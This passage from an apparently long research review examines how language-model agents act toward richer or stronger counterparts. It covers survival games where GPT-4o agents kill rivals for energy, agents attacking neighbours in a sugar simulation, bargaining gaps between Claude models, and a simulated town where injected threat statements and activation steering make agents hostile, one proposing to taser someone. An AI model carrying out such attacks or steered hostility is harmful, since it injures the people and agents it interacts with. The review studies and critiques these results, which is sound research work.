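| 6 | 16 | 58 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 0.40 |

Pasichnyk concluded that cooperation peaks at medium pressure and falls on either side. It fell under harsh pressure mostly because the agents died early. Per turn, the hungriest agents traded about twice as often as the best-fed ones. Most pressure levels had only a single run, so the exact pattern could easily be luck, but nothing suggests that hunger made these agents less willing to trade.

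Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, ruled out useful trade by placing two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Every move used energy, and an agent could share its own or kill the other agent and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of trials. These percentages are consistent with as few as six trials per model.

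Both agents were equally poor, so none of these attacks was a response to a richer agent. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7%. Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a sign that the original attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. It could equally mean that GPT-4o was continuing a survival story without the added sentence and playing a friendly game with it.

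### Whom hungry agents attack

To tell need from fear or envy, it helps to know the victim's wealth as well as the attacker's. Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues, in *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, logged both in a simulation where GPT-4o-mini agents gathered sugar and could attack their neighbours. The winner of a fight took all the loser's sugar and the loser died. Agents attacked in very few of the roughly 376,000 cases where they had the chance:

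| Attacker's sugar compared with its neighbour's | Attack rate |
|---|---|
| More than 100 units richer | 2.6% |
| 5 to 10 units poorer | 0.8% |
| More than 100 units poorer | 1.5% |

The richest agents had the highest attack rate, whereas the poorest should have had it if agents mainly attacked out of fear or envy of the rich. Moroni and colleagues attribute the smaller rise among very poor agents to desperation, which is more plausible than fear or envy because agents couldn't see how much sugar their neighbours had. These very poor agents had little chance of winning, because the side with more sugar won almost every fight, but the prompt hadn't told them that.

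Moroni and colleagues also suggest that the agents estimated their neighbours' strength, perhaps from memories of earlier fights. A simpler explanation is possible, because each agent knew how much sugar it had itself, and an agent with a lot of sugar is usually richer than its neighbour. The pattern could therefore come entirely from how agents behave when they themselves are rich or poor. Moroni and colleagues could test this by checking whether agents with the same amount of sugar attack richer and poorer neighbours at the same rate.

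### Crossing wealth with the power to harm

A better experiment would vary the partner's wealth and its power to do harm separately. In one such design, the agent under test always starts with 10 units of savings, and its partner is a fixed program that starts with either 10 or 30. In every round the partner has already joined a joint project, so the agent can't refuse because it doubts the partner will take part. If the agent joins too, it pays 2 units up front and gets 6 back, a gain of 4, and the partner also gains 4. If the agent works alone, it gains 3 and the partner gains nothing.

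In half the games, the partner can raid the agent's savings while the agent is away at the project. A raid succeeds 50% of the time for an equal partner and 75% of the time for the richer one (the contest function with *m* = 1), and a successful raid takes 4 units. An agent that works alone stays at home, which keeps its savings safe. In the other half of the games, the prompt describes raids in the same words but adds that they can't reach this agent's savings, so the language is equally alarming in both versions. The program never raids, so all the agents see the same history.

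Suppose the agent thinks there is a 40% chance of a raid. It then expects to lose an average of 0.8 units by joining an equal partner and 1.2 units by joining the richer one. Joining gains only 1 unit more than working alone, so the agent joins the equal partner and refuses the richer one. When raids can't reach its savings, it joins both.

If it compares total wealth, an inequity-averse agent with an α of 0.8 instead refuses the richer partner whether or not raids are possible. In the first round with that partner, joining would leave the agent with 14 units and the partner with 34, which the agent values at −2. Working alone would leave them with 13 and 30, which it values at −0.6.

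Deference needs a second measure, because a deferential agent would probably follow its partner into the project. In separate games, the agent divides 8 units between itself and the partner before the partner decides whether to raid. This table shows what each explanation predicts if it acts alone:

| Explanation | Joins when raids can't reach it | Joins when raids can reach it | Share offered to the richer partner |
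|---|---|---|---|
| **Fear** | Equally often with both partners | Less often, especially with the richer partner | Larger only if the partner can raid |
| **Inequity aversion** | Less often with the richer partner | Less often with the richer partner, by the same amount | Small in both cases |
| **Own scarcity** | Equally often with both partners | Equally often with both partners | The same as for an equal partner |
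| **Best response to the project's payoffs** | Always | Always | None |
| **Deference** | At least as often with the richer partner | At least as often with the richer partner | Larger in both cases |

An agent that avoids a likely raid is also making a best response, but to the danger rather than to the project's payoffs, so the best-response row leaves out raids.

Scarcity and payoffs each need a further check. Cutting both agents' savings to 2 units leaves the tested agent poor but without a richer partner, and joining the project would use up all its savings. Lowering the project's gain from 4 to 2 makes working alone more profitable, whoever the partner is. If the agent's choices change in these conditions, it responds to poverty or payoffs even without a wealth gap.

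The main result is how much more the agent avoids the richer partner when raids are possible than when raids can't reach the agent. Suppose that, when raids are possible, the agent joins the equal partner 70% of the time and the richer one 40% of the time, a drop of 30 points. If the drop is 10 points when raids can't reach the agent, then the richer partner's power to do harm accounts for 20 of the 30 points, and something else, perhaps envy, accounts for the other 10.

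This comparison could still miss fear in an agent that refuses everybody once raids are possible, because its rate of joining is already zero and can't be lower with the richer partner. The experimenter would have to adjust the size of the raid until the agent sometimes joins. Some agents should estimate the chance of a raid before they choose. If the extra drop appears mainly among agents with high estimates, they were probably responding to the threat they perceived as well as to the gap in resources. Other agents should play without being asked for an estimate, because giving one might draw their attention to the danger.

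### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

The reasons models give often fit their choices badly, so asking an agent why it refused is unreliable, though it would be much easier. In Ramamoorthy and colleagues' game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose 4 points for itself and 2 for the rival, and said this was good because both models would gain. Another option would have given both of them more, with 5 for Claude and 7 for the rival. Claude also mentioned its modest advantage over the rival, which explains the choice better. DeepSeek-V3 likewise gave ethical reasons for choices that maximised its lead.

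Self-ratings have the same problem. GPT-5-mini gave the most envious answers of the eight models on a questionnaire about being outperformed, but Llama-4-Maverick was the most destructive in the points game. When Ramamoorthy and colleagues asked the models directly whether they behaved enviously, they mostly denied it.

Agents also use the language of threat when no richer agent is involved. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), an agent with a prompt about its own survival and reproduction attacked another agent of the same type during a food shortage and called it "most dangerous". The victim had not provoked the attack and never fought back. A researcher who searched the transcripts for words about danger would count this as fear, but it would not be fear of a richer agent.

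An agent can also leave an important cause out of its stated reasons. The GPT-4o agents that attacked wrote that they needed energy to survive, which was true. But adding one sentence about a game to the prompt prevented most of the attacks, though energy was just as scarce. An attacker can't be expected to mention a sentence missing from its prompt, so only comparing prompts reveals that sentence's effect.

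## Whether agents notice that a counterpart has more

An agent has to notice a counterpart's advantage before it can see it as a threat. Gaps in model capability are especially easy to miss because a stronger model's messages can look much like a weaker one's.

### Stated and inferred gaps

A prompt that describes a resource gap often focuses on the agent's own weakness rather than its counterpart's strength. In the simulated house sale in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), the weak buyer reads that it can't pay more than $235,000, that its family needs a house as soon as possible and that this seller is its only option. This buyer might concede because it needs a house, without considering the seller's position. A prompt that described a seller with several other interested buyers, without changing the buyer's own situation, would better test whether the buyer notices the seller's advantage.

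Agents can also discover a resource gap by asking. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated sales of cars, electronics and houses between language-model agents. Each buyer had a budget and was told not to reveal it unless necessary, but many did so when the seller asked early in the conversation. Sellers moved their price towards the budget, even when the budget was above the retail price, and some buyers accepted without objecting. These sellers treated the buyer's ability to pay more as an opportunity rather than a danger.

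Neither spending nor announcements are a fully reliable guide to an agent's resources. A partner that spends freely may be careless rather than rich, and a dominant agent may make false announcements.

### Recognising another model

To detect a capability gap, an agent would need some idea of which model it is dealing with. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, call this ability interlocutor awareness. They had nine models answer questions in mathematics, coding, summarising, conversation, politics and ethics. Another model then read a single answer and chose which of five families (GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama or Mistral) had produced it, or said that it couldn't tell.

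Models scored best on answers from their own family, and many identified these more than 90% of the time. Choi and colleagues interpret this as self-recognition, but models could get the same result by naming their own family every time. Because two of the nine models were GPT models, an identifier that always answered "GPT" would be right about every GPT answer and have an F1 score (which also penalises false identifications) of about 0.36. In a check with shuffled answer options, the GPT identifiers scored 0.36 for GPT and at most 0.07 for any other family. Claude identifiers were better at telling families apart, scoring 0.41 for Claude, 0.38 for GPT and 0.20 for Mistral, although they scored zero for DeepSeek.

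A model's family says little about its strength, since each family includes both weak and strong models. Choi and colleagues therefore also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the exact name and size range of four models whose code it had read. It was right this often:

| Model that wrote the code | Family | Exact name | Size range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 42% | 0% | 75% |
| **Mistral Instruct v0.3** | 26% | 13% | 25% |
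| **Llama 3.1** | 3% | 0% | 15% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 41% | 26% | 15% |

With four size ranges, random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Only the result for Haiku is higher, and it is hard to interpret because Choi and colleagues list Haiku's size as unknown.

Recognition also depended on the age of the model being identified. Identifiers were right 33.8% of the time about models released before their own training data ended, and 14.9% of the time about later ones. Random guessing among the five families would be right 20% of the time. Newer models tend to be stronger, so an agent may be worst at recognising the counterparts most likely to be more capable than it is.

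An agent may also mistake a stronger counterpart for one like itself. Llama 3.3, for example, attributed a summary by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the Llama family. Yao and colleagues' agents likewise tended to assume that their opponents shared their valuation. An agent that assumes its counterpart is equally capable will not notice a gap.

All the models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better, especially if they can look up their counterparts online. The models making the identifications were also responding to a direct question, whereas an agent in the middle of a negotiation might never try to identify the model it faces.

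### How a partner's name changes behaviour

Choi and colleagues also told models who their partner was and measured the effect. In one test, a model explained mathematics problems to another model, which then had to solve them. Weaker solvers improved by up to 10% when the explainer was told their names, apparently because the explainer then gave them more structured explanations. Stronger solvers' results hardly changed, perhaps because they needed less help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained about equally well with or without the solver's name.

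In another test, the partner acted as a judge and chose between two answers from the same model, one written with knowledge of the judge's identity and one without. For most models, the informed answer won more often. DeepSeek was an exception, as its informed answers won only 0.63 times for every loss when it knew it would be judging itself. When models tried to get around another model's safeguards, telling them which model they were targeting made no clear difference.

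The tests show that models can use a partner's identity once they know it, but they provide no evidence of fear. Writing to please a judge resembles deference because the judge has power over the outcome, but the judge couldn't take anything from the model, and the solver shared the explainer's goal.

### When a stronger model bargains with a weaker one

The only one of these bargaining experiments with real goods was Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings on the company's Slack without human approval, with a budget of $100 each. The company ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. People exchanged their goods only after one of the all-Opus runs, which produced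 186 deals worth just over $4,000, so the evidence on unequal models comes from deals that were never carried out.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic notes that the estimates may be somewhat too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

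Participants mostly didn't notice the difference between being represented by Opus and by Haiku. They rated the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku deals at 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Anthropic had shown them the results of all four runs without telling them which models had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. That difference could easily be chance, but the group is too small to rule out a modest preference for Opus. The survey covered only people, so it can't show whether the Haiku agents suspected that they were dealing with a better negotiator.

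The experiments by Zhu and colleagues had no human users and no real transactions. They compared unequal pairs of models with two copies of DeepSeek-R1, using 39 cases in which every pair reached a deal:

| Weaker model facing DeepSeek-R1 | Extra paid as buyer | Lost revenue as seller |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 2% | 14% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 2% | 8% |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 1% | 7% |

The losses are measured as shares of the sale price. A weak seller loses a larger share of its profit, because profit is only what remains after the wholesale cost. The percentages come from average payments of more than a million dollars, so they probably reflect mostly house sales. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether the weaker agents noticed their disadvantage, and the buyers that accepted prices above retail without objecting gave no sign of noticing.

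*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which models differed in how well they handled noisy search results and resisted manipulation. The performance gaps widened as the market became more complex. A weaker agent could therefore lose out through a poor search before exchanging any offers with a stronger one.

A more capable model doesn't always earn more in a negotiation. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) concludes that capability leads to more balanced deals. In its simulated supply chain, buyers using GPT-4o-mini earned $3,349 per deal and buyers using the much newer GPT-5.2 earned $2,059, counting only deals in which neither side accepted a loss. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) gives this conclusion some support. As a buyer, OpenAI's o3 kept between 44% and 50% of the available gains whether items were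 cheap or expensive, while weaker models' shares varied more.

The evidence on model size is also mixed. Zhu and colleagues found that larger Qwen models consistently got better deals, whereas *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistently strong link between size and performance. In that study, every model did worse as a buyer when the seller had a monopoly. A buyer would therefore have learned more about its prospects by asking whether there were other sellers than by identifying the seller's model.

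### Visible and hidden wealth

In *Inequality and visibility of wealth in experimental social networks* (2015), Nishi, Shirado and colleagues revealed wealth to some groups of people and hid it from others. Their experiment had 1,462 participants in 80 sessions. Each person belonged to a network of about 17 and started with around five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, people could either pay 50 units per neighbour to give each neighbour 100 units, or give nothing. They then saw what their neighbours had done, and some could make or break connections.

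Every group had an average starting wealth of 500 units, but some groups began equal while others had rich and poor members. In half the conditions, people could see their neighbours' wealth as well as their own. Cooperation was about 21 percentage points lower when neighbours' wealth was visible. The initial level of inequality had no detectable effect on cooperation.

Fear of richer neighbours does not explain this drop well. A rich neighbour could give or withhold only the same 100 units as a poor one, and nobody could take from anyone else. In the most unequal groups with visible wealth, people who were richer than their neighbours were less likely to cooperate than poorer people. Fear of the rich would probably have made the poorer people hold back more. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) benchmarked its agents against a 2016 experiment with people,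 in which unequal endowments likewise reduced contributions from rich players but not from the others.

Nishi and colleagues suggest that seeing wealth may make people compare themselves with others, treat the game as a competition or worry about coming last, but they didn't test these explanations. Shirado told the Yale Daily News that the researchers didn't know why people defected more, though people seemed to find something unfair in the inequality.

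Language-model agents don't reliably reproduce the effect. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 30 simulated versions of classic human experiments. One task closely resembles Nishi and colleagues' comparison of visible and hidden wealth, but has only eight agents and five rounds. Each model was tested with five sets of simulated personalities, which gave 40 comparisons. Visible wealth shifted the outcome in the same direction as in humans in 12 comparisons, in the opposite direction in 21, and not at all in 7.

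This split could easily be chance, so it isn't good evidence that visible wealth makes models cooperate more. It does suggest that researchers can't assume models will react as people did. The wording of the prompt may matter too. When Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the instructions that set up the agents' role, GLM-5.3's net score across all 30 tasks (the share of results in the human direction minus the share in the opposite direction) ranged from 0.22 to 0.59.

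In the comparisons where visibility made no difference, the agents may have overlooked their neighbours' wealth, or noticed it and not cared.

### Two possible errors

An agent can make two mistakes about a richer or more capable counterpart. It can fear a harmless advantage and lose the benefits of cooperation, or it can miss a harmful advantage and leave itself exposed. The raiding game from the previous section shows what each mistake costs. If the richer partner tries to raid, it succeeds 75% of the time and takes 4 units, so the agent loses 3 units on average:

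| | Partner won't raid | Partner will try to raid |
|---|---|---|
| **Join the project** | Gains 4 | Gains 1 on average |
| **Work alone** | Gains 3 | Gains 3 |

The agent loses 1 unit if it refuses a harmless partner and 2 units if it joins a raider. If *q* is the chance that the partner will try to raid, refusing is better when 2*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, which means *q* is above one third. This threshold falls as the harm from a raid rises, so an agent with a lot to lose may sensibly refuse many partners that would not have raided.

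An agent with a fairly accurate sense of danger can do worse than one that trusts everyone. Suppose 10 out of 100 richer partners would raid, and an agent loses 2 units to each raider it trusts and 1 unit for each harmless partner it refuses. An agent that trusts everyone loses 20 units. A more suspicious agent spots 8 of the 10 raiders but also wrongly suspects 18 of the 90 harmless partners. It loses 4 units to the raiders it misses and 18 by refusing harmless partners, or 22 in total. It does worse because only 8 of its 26 suspects are raiders, slightly below the one-third threshold at which refusing suspects breaks even.

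An agent that simply becomes more or less suspicious makes fewer errors of one kind but more of the other. To reduce both, it needs better information about its counterpart's abilities and intentions.

The two errors also differ in how easily an agent can learn from them. An agent that refuses a harmless partner never finds out that the partner was harmless, so its fear can persist unless it sometimes takes a small risk. An agent will notice a raid on its savings but may miss a bad bargain. The owner of the broken bicycle could know that $38 was a poor price only because Anthropic had run the same market with a better seller.

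## How perceived threat changes behaviour in a simulated town

In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had two groups of language-model agents share a small town for three simulated days and told agents that the other group was dangerous. Because the experimenters supplied this judgment, the study tests only whether agents act on it.

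### The town and the injected statements

The town and its 25 residents, who include a café owner, a pub owner and a college professor, come from an earlier simulation by Park and colleagues. Each resident has its own personality and memory, plans its day, walks around and talks to the people it meets. Abdurahman and colleagues randomly put 12 residents in one group and 13 in the other. Agents in Group A knew only that they belonged to Group A and that a Group B existed. Neither group was systematically richer or stronger.

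Throughout each run, every agent's prompts and memory also contained four statements about the other group. Two concerned realistic threat, to physical safety and economic security, and two concerned symbolic threat, to values and traditions. The researchers asserted or denied each kind of threat separately, which made four versions of the town, and ran each version ten times. In one version, the statements described an agent that strongly felt the other group threatened its physical safety and economic security, but did not feel the group threatened its values or traditions.

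Every version told the agents either that they felt threatened or that they didn't. Some of the difference in behaviour could therefore come from the reassurance of being told they didn't.

A larger Mistral model then labelled descriptions of actions between members of the two groups as hostile or not. Hostile actions included insults, harassment and discrimination as well as violence. The label doesn't distinguish an unprovoked attack from retaliation.

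The researchers also regularly copied an agent's current state and questioned the copy, so that the answers couldn't affect the original agent. The copies rated the threat close to 7 on a 7-point scale when the statements asserted it and close to 1 when the statements denied it, and these ratings hardly changed over the three days. The agents clearly registered the statements, but the ratings aren't evidence that they can judge danger, because the answer was already in their prompts.

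### Why the researchers chose Mistral

The agents ran on Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. In preliminary tests with larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, agents showed no hostility or refused to produce any. Abdurahman and colleagues chose Mistral because its training restricts it less. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) supports their reasoning, as it found that safety training makes models portray villains less convincingly.

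The researchers had good reason to choose a model that could be hostile, because an experiment can't show which threat raises hostility if hostility is always zero. However, the effect sizes apply to a model selected for this reason. The same statements would apparently have produced few hostile acts in GPT-4o or Claude 3.7, though they might still have made those models less cooperative.

Newer models may also behave differently. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) had 18 models divide points between members of their own group and another, both arbitrarily named. Among the models that favoured their own group because of the name alone, this favouritism typically fell from about 6 points out of 10 to about 2 once agents could keep points for themselves. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no favouritism even after ten rounds of play. But GPT-6 Astra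 responded strongly to a scripted history in which each group had favoured its own members. A model that is fair in ordinary play may therefore still react to text an experimenter puts in its context, such as Abdurahman and colleagues' statements.

### Finding a direction for threat

Abdurahman and colleagues also looked for a representation of threat inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers called activations. If texts about threat shift these numbers in a consistent way, the average shift gives a direction. Researchers can measure how far the activations lie along that direction, or move them further along it.

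To find the direction for realistic threat, the researchers gave the model 120 short scenes in which another group threatened the reader's safety or resources and 120 similar scenes in which it didn't. In one threatening scene, people from another group block a subway entrance. In one of the others, they organise volunteers to escort the reader's group between stops at night. For each scene, the researchers recorded the activations at the last token (the last word or piece of a word). They then subtracted the average for the harmless scenes from the average for the threatening ones and scaled the result to length 1:

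$$v = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{threat}} - \bar{h}_{\text{control}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{threat}} - \bar{h}_{\text{control}} \rVert}$$

A new text with activations $h$ gets the score $v \cdot h$, which is higher the further its activations lie in the threat direction. The researchers found a direction for symbolic threat the same way, using scenes about values and traditions.

They then tested each direction on 300 new scenes of each kind. Threatening scenes scored higher than the matching harmless ones, with a Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread) of 2.90 for realistic threat and 1.25 for symbolic threat. The statements used in the town also moved the scores as intended. For example, statements asserting only realistic threat averaged 0.62 on the realistic direction, while statements denying both threats averaged −0.64.

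It is less clear that the directions represent threat as such. Many of the harmless scenes are actively friendly, so the directions could partly separate help from harm. Unrelated scenes, such as a man looking at a bus timetable, should settle this, but their published figures are inconsistent. On the realistic direction, the friendly scenes average −1.43 and the unrelated scenes average 0.93. The reported distance between the friendly and threatening scores puts the threatening scenes at 0.18 at most, which is below the unrelated scenes, yet Abdurahman and colleagues report that the threatening scenes scored well above them. Unless the figures are on different scales, at least one of them is wrong.

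### Steering towards hostility and towards threat

To find the direction for hostility, Abdurahman and colleagues wrote 20 everyday encounters between members of the two groups and instructed the model to respond to each in a hostile or a peaceful way. They used GPT-4o to filter out responses that didn't follow the instruction, then subtracted the average activations for peaceful responses from the average for hostile ones.

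They then used the directions to steer the model, which means changing its activations while it writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive α pushes the model in the chosen direction and a negative α pushes it the other way. For this test, the researchers took new threat directions from the statements used in the town. The model responded to 20 new encounters that mentioned no threat, and GPT-4o rated its responses from 1 (friendly) through 2 (neutral) and 3 (mildly hostile, such as avoidance) to 5 (threats or violence):

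| Direction | α = −2 | α = 0 | α = 2 | Cohen's *d*, α = 2 against 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hostility** | 1.40 | 1.63 | 4.44 | 5.22 |
| **Realistic threat** | 1.29 | 1.31 | 1.59 | 0.55 |
| **Symbolic threat** | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.70 | 0.78 |

Steering towards hostility made the model propose violence. When someone from the other group talked during a film, for example, it proposed shocking the person with a taser. Steering towards threat only made the model a little less friendly in this test, with an average response between friendly and neutral. Abdurahman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the threat states cause hostile behaviour.

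One possible reason for the difference, Abdurahman and colleagues suggest, is that the threat directions carry over details from the statements, which interfere with the encounter in the prompt. At a strength of 5, the model did lose track of ordinary scenes, such as a person shopping for groceries, and produced repetitive fragments about survival and confrontation.

The way the researchers built the directions probably matters too. The hostility direction comes from hostile responses to similar encounters, so adding it pushes the model almost directly towards a hostile response. A threat direction comes from statements about the other group, so to produce hostility it has to change how the model represents that group, and that change may have only a weak effect on what the model does. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) found that Qwen 2.5-7B had partly different directions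 for being altruistic itself and for expecting altruism from others. They didn't study threat, but their result makes it plausible that a model's expectations can change without much change in its behaviour.

The researchers also chose the layers to steer based on how well they separated hostile from peaceful responses. If they steered threat at the same layers, the hostility direction had an advantage. *VSPO* (2026) notes that the effects of steering can depend heavily on how researchers build the direction and on the layer and strength they choose. The gap between 5.22 and 0.55 is therefore a poor measure of how strongly threat leads to hostility.

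The test encounters were also mild. In one, a member of the other group stepped ahead in a queue and immediately apologised. Politeness may be a sensible response even to someone from a dangerous group.

GPT-4o rated what the model wrote, which can differ from how the model would act. When Sun and Zhang steered Qwen strongly towards altruism in a game about making amends, its altruism rating tripled but the amount it offered rose by only half.

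### What the agents did

In the town, Abdurahman and colleagues predicted how many hostile actions each agent would take per hour, given how active it was. With *R* for realistic threat, *S* for symbolic threat and *C* for the agent's peaceful contact with the other group in the previous hour, the main part of their model is

$$\text{rate} = \exp(b_0 + 0.33R + 0.16S - 0.15RS - 0.46C + \dots)$$

Because of the exponential, each term multiplies the rate. A coefficient of 0.33 means that the rate rises by a factor of $e^{0.33}$, or 1.39, when *R* rises by 1. The researchers don't say whether they coded a denied and an asserted threat as 0 and 1 or as −1 and 1, and the second would make the effects much larger. The three threat coefficients have the same standard error (0.06), which suggests −1 and 1, because the other coding would normally give the interaction a larger error. Here are the hostile-action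 rates for both codings, relative to a town where the statements deny both threats:

| Asserted threat | Coded 0 and 1 | Coded −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Symbolic only** | 1.17 | 1.86 |
| **Realistic only** | 1.39 | 2.61 |
| **Both** | 1.40 | 2.66 |

With either coding, realistic threat raises hostility more than symbolic threat does, and adding symbolic threat to realistic threat makes almost no difference. In the model's activations, however, statements about symbolic threat scored higher on the hostility direction than statements about realistic threat, so a researcher who looked only at the activations would have wrongly predicted that symbolic threat raises hostility more.

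Hostility was rare in every version. The model for the whole town implies that about one action in a thousand was hostile, counting ordinary actions such as eating and walking. Realistic threat had a correlation of only 0.05 with an agent's average rate of hostile actions, so it explains very little of the difference between agents, and personality and chance probably mattered much more.

Hostility peaked early and then declined, even though the statements stayed in place and the copies kept rating the threat near the maximum. An agent's rating of a threat is therefore not enough to predict how it will act.

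The coefficient of −0.46 for peaceful contact means that the rate of hostile actions is 37% lower when contact in the previous hour is one unit higher, probably one standard deviation. Contact may have calmed the agents, but the researchers didn't control how much contact they had, so it could also be a sign that their situation was already calm.

Realistic threat also increased hateful language, but agents that used more hateful language weren't more hostile in the next hour. Ingroup bias, the belief that one's own group is more moral, trustworthy, competent and kind, was a better predictor of hostility. Abdurahman and colleagues estimate that symbolic threat led to hostility only through this bias, while realistic threat also had a direct effect of 0.17. They put the direct effect of symbolic threat at zero, but the 95% interval runs from −0.21 to 0.21, so the effect could be as large as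 that of realistic threat.

The basic pattern also appeared in other sets of runs, though not always as strongly. In a pilot whose prompts stressed the importance of the groups, the coefficient for realistic threat was 0.11 and its interaction with symbolic threat was −0.13, so realistic threat made essentially no difference when the statements also asserted symbolic threat.

The evidence on cooperation, as distinct from hostility, is mixed. In a later set of runs, threat didn't change how often agents had peaceful contact with the other group, but under both kinds of threat they said they were less willing to collaborate. In a separate experiment, six agents with businesses or senior jobs looked for staff. Realistic threat made them less likely to favour candidates from either group, with a larger drop for candidates from the other group. Because hiring can benefit both sides, this is the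 study's best evidence that threat reduces cooperation.

### Large and small groups

Abdurahman and colleagues also ran towns with 20 agents in one group and 5 in the other. The groups lived in separate areas in some towns and were mixed in others. Nobody told the agents about the group sizes or the segregation. The researchers conclude that the majority supplied most of the hostility, especially in segregated towns. In their town-level model, the coefficients were 0.51 for being the majority, −0.95 for segregation and 1.03 for the combination.

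How much more hostile the majority was again depends on the coding. This table gives the rates relative to a minority in a mixed town:

| Group | Coded 0 and 1 | Coded −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Minority, mixed town** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Majority, mixed town** | 1.67 | 0.35 |
| **Minority, segregated town** | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| **Majority, segregated town** | 1.80 | 0.41 |

In segregated towns, the majority is clearly more hostile under both codings. In mixed towns, minority members are almost three times as hostile as majority members under the −1 and 1 coding, which the standard errors again support. The majority would still commit almost 60% of the hostile acts if all agents were equally active, because it has four times as many members.

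The minority's higher rate in mixed towns may be due to having more chances to be hostile. With 5 agents among 20, most of the people a minority agent meets belong to the other group. Segregation removes many of those encounters, which could also explain the very low rate for minorities in segregated towns.

The result is also less certain than it appears in the model of whole towns. When Abdurahman and colleagues analysed individual agents and allowed for each agent's usual level of hostility, neither majority status (0.08, *p* = 0.79) nor its combination with segregation (0.42, *p* = 0.14) had a significant effect. In segregated towns, group membership depended on home address, so the same few neighbours may have formed the minority in many runs. If those neighbours happened to have peaceful personalities, the minority would look peaceful for reasons unrelated to its size.

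The study gives little reason to believe that weakness makes agents hostile, but it doesn't refute the idea. If weakness does have this effect, it should be because weaker agents perceive more threat, as people on the militarily weaker side did in Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero's experiments. In the town, the statements gave both groups the same level of threat, so being in the smaller group couldn't add to it. Being in the majority also wasn't much of an advantage, because it brought no special power to seize property or make rules. At most, the experiment shows which group acts on a threat when both perceive it equally. Moroni and colleagues' sugar gatherers are better evidence against the idea, because they attacked most often when they were rich themselves.

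### Threat without a resource gap

The threat in the study never came from a difference in resources, which is the study's main limit for understanding how agents respond to richer ones. The agents read that they felt economically threatened, but the other group was no wealthier and had no plan to take anything from them. The study therefore can't show whether an agent would notice a real advantage or consider it dangerous. It also can't separate fear of a richer agent from envy or scarcity.

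The agents may also have treated the statements partly as acting instructions and written what a frightened person would do. The weak effect of steering towards threat fits this explanation, though the steering method could equally be the cause.

Asserted threats matter in practice because anyone who can write to an agent's context can assert one. They can also influence people. In *How defense rhetoric escalates intergroup conflict* (2025), leaders claimed that their groups needed to defend themselves against others that posed no threat, and followers then paid more to fight them.

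With fairly small changes, experimenters could use the same town to study a real resource gap. They could give Group B all the shops and the power to refuse service, and remove the statements about threat. If Group A's threat ratings then rose, its agents would have worked out the danger for themselves, and the existing measures of hiring, contact and hostile acts would show how they responded.

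## Attacking first out of fear

Two agents can end up fighting even though neither wants to, because each expects the other to strike first. An attack made for this reason is pre-emptive, whereas a preventive attack is made because the attacker expects the other side to be stronger later. Agents with equal resources can also fear a first strike, but a resource gap changes what each side stands to lose by waiting.

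### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term security dilemma for a situation in which one side's efforts to protect itself make another less safe. Most precautions don't have this effect. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gives the example of bars on windows, which hinder only burglars. Before the First World War, however, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and the same ships could raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany started building a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary objected that a superior German navy would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would help Britain reach Berlin. Jervis agreed that Germany intended to use its fleet against Britain, but pointed out that the British often overlooked the threat their own navy posed to German trade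 and colonies.

A side that doesn't understand the dilemma makes it worse. If it assumes others know it is peaceful, it will see no innocent reason for them to arm in response and will take their new weapons as proof of hostility.

Jervis argued that the harm an agent would suffer if exploited drives the dilemma most strongly. In his example, a stag hunter who will starve if he eats nothing that day may well chase a rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions, because he can't survive being wrong about them. An agent that could survive a betrayal can wait to see what the others do.

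Wealth should therefore make an agent more relaxed and easier to cooperate with. But Jervis added that if a state is safe because it is more powerful than most others, it can also safely exploit them, so its more vulnerable neighbours grow apprehensive and arm themselves.

### Fear of the other side's fear

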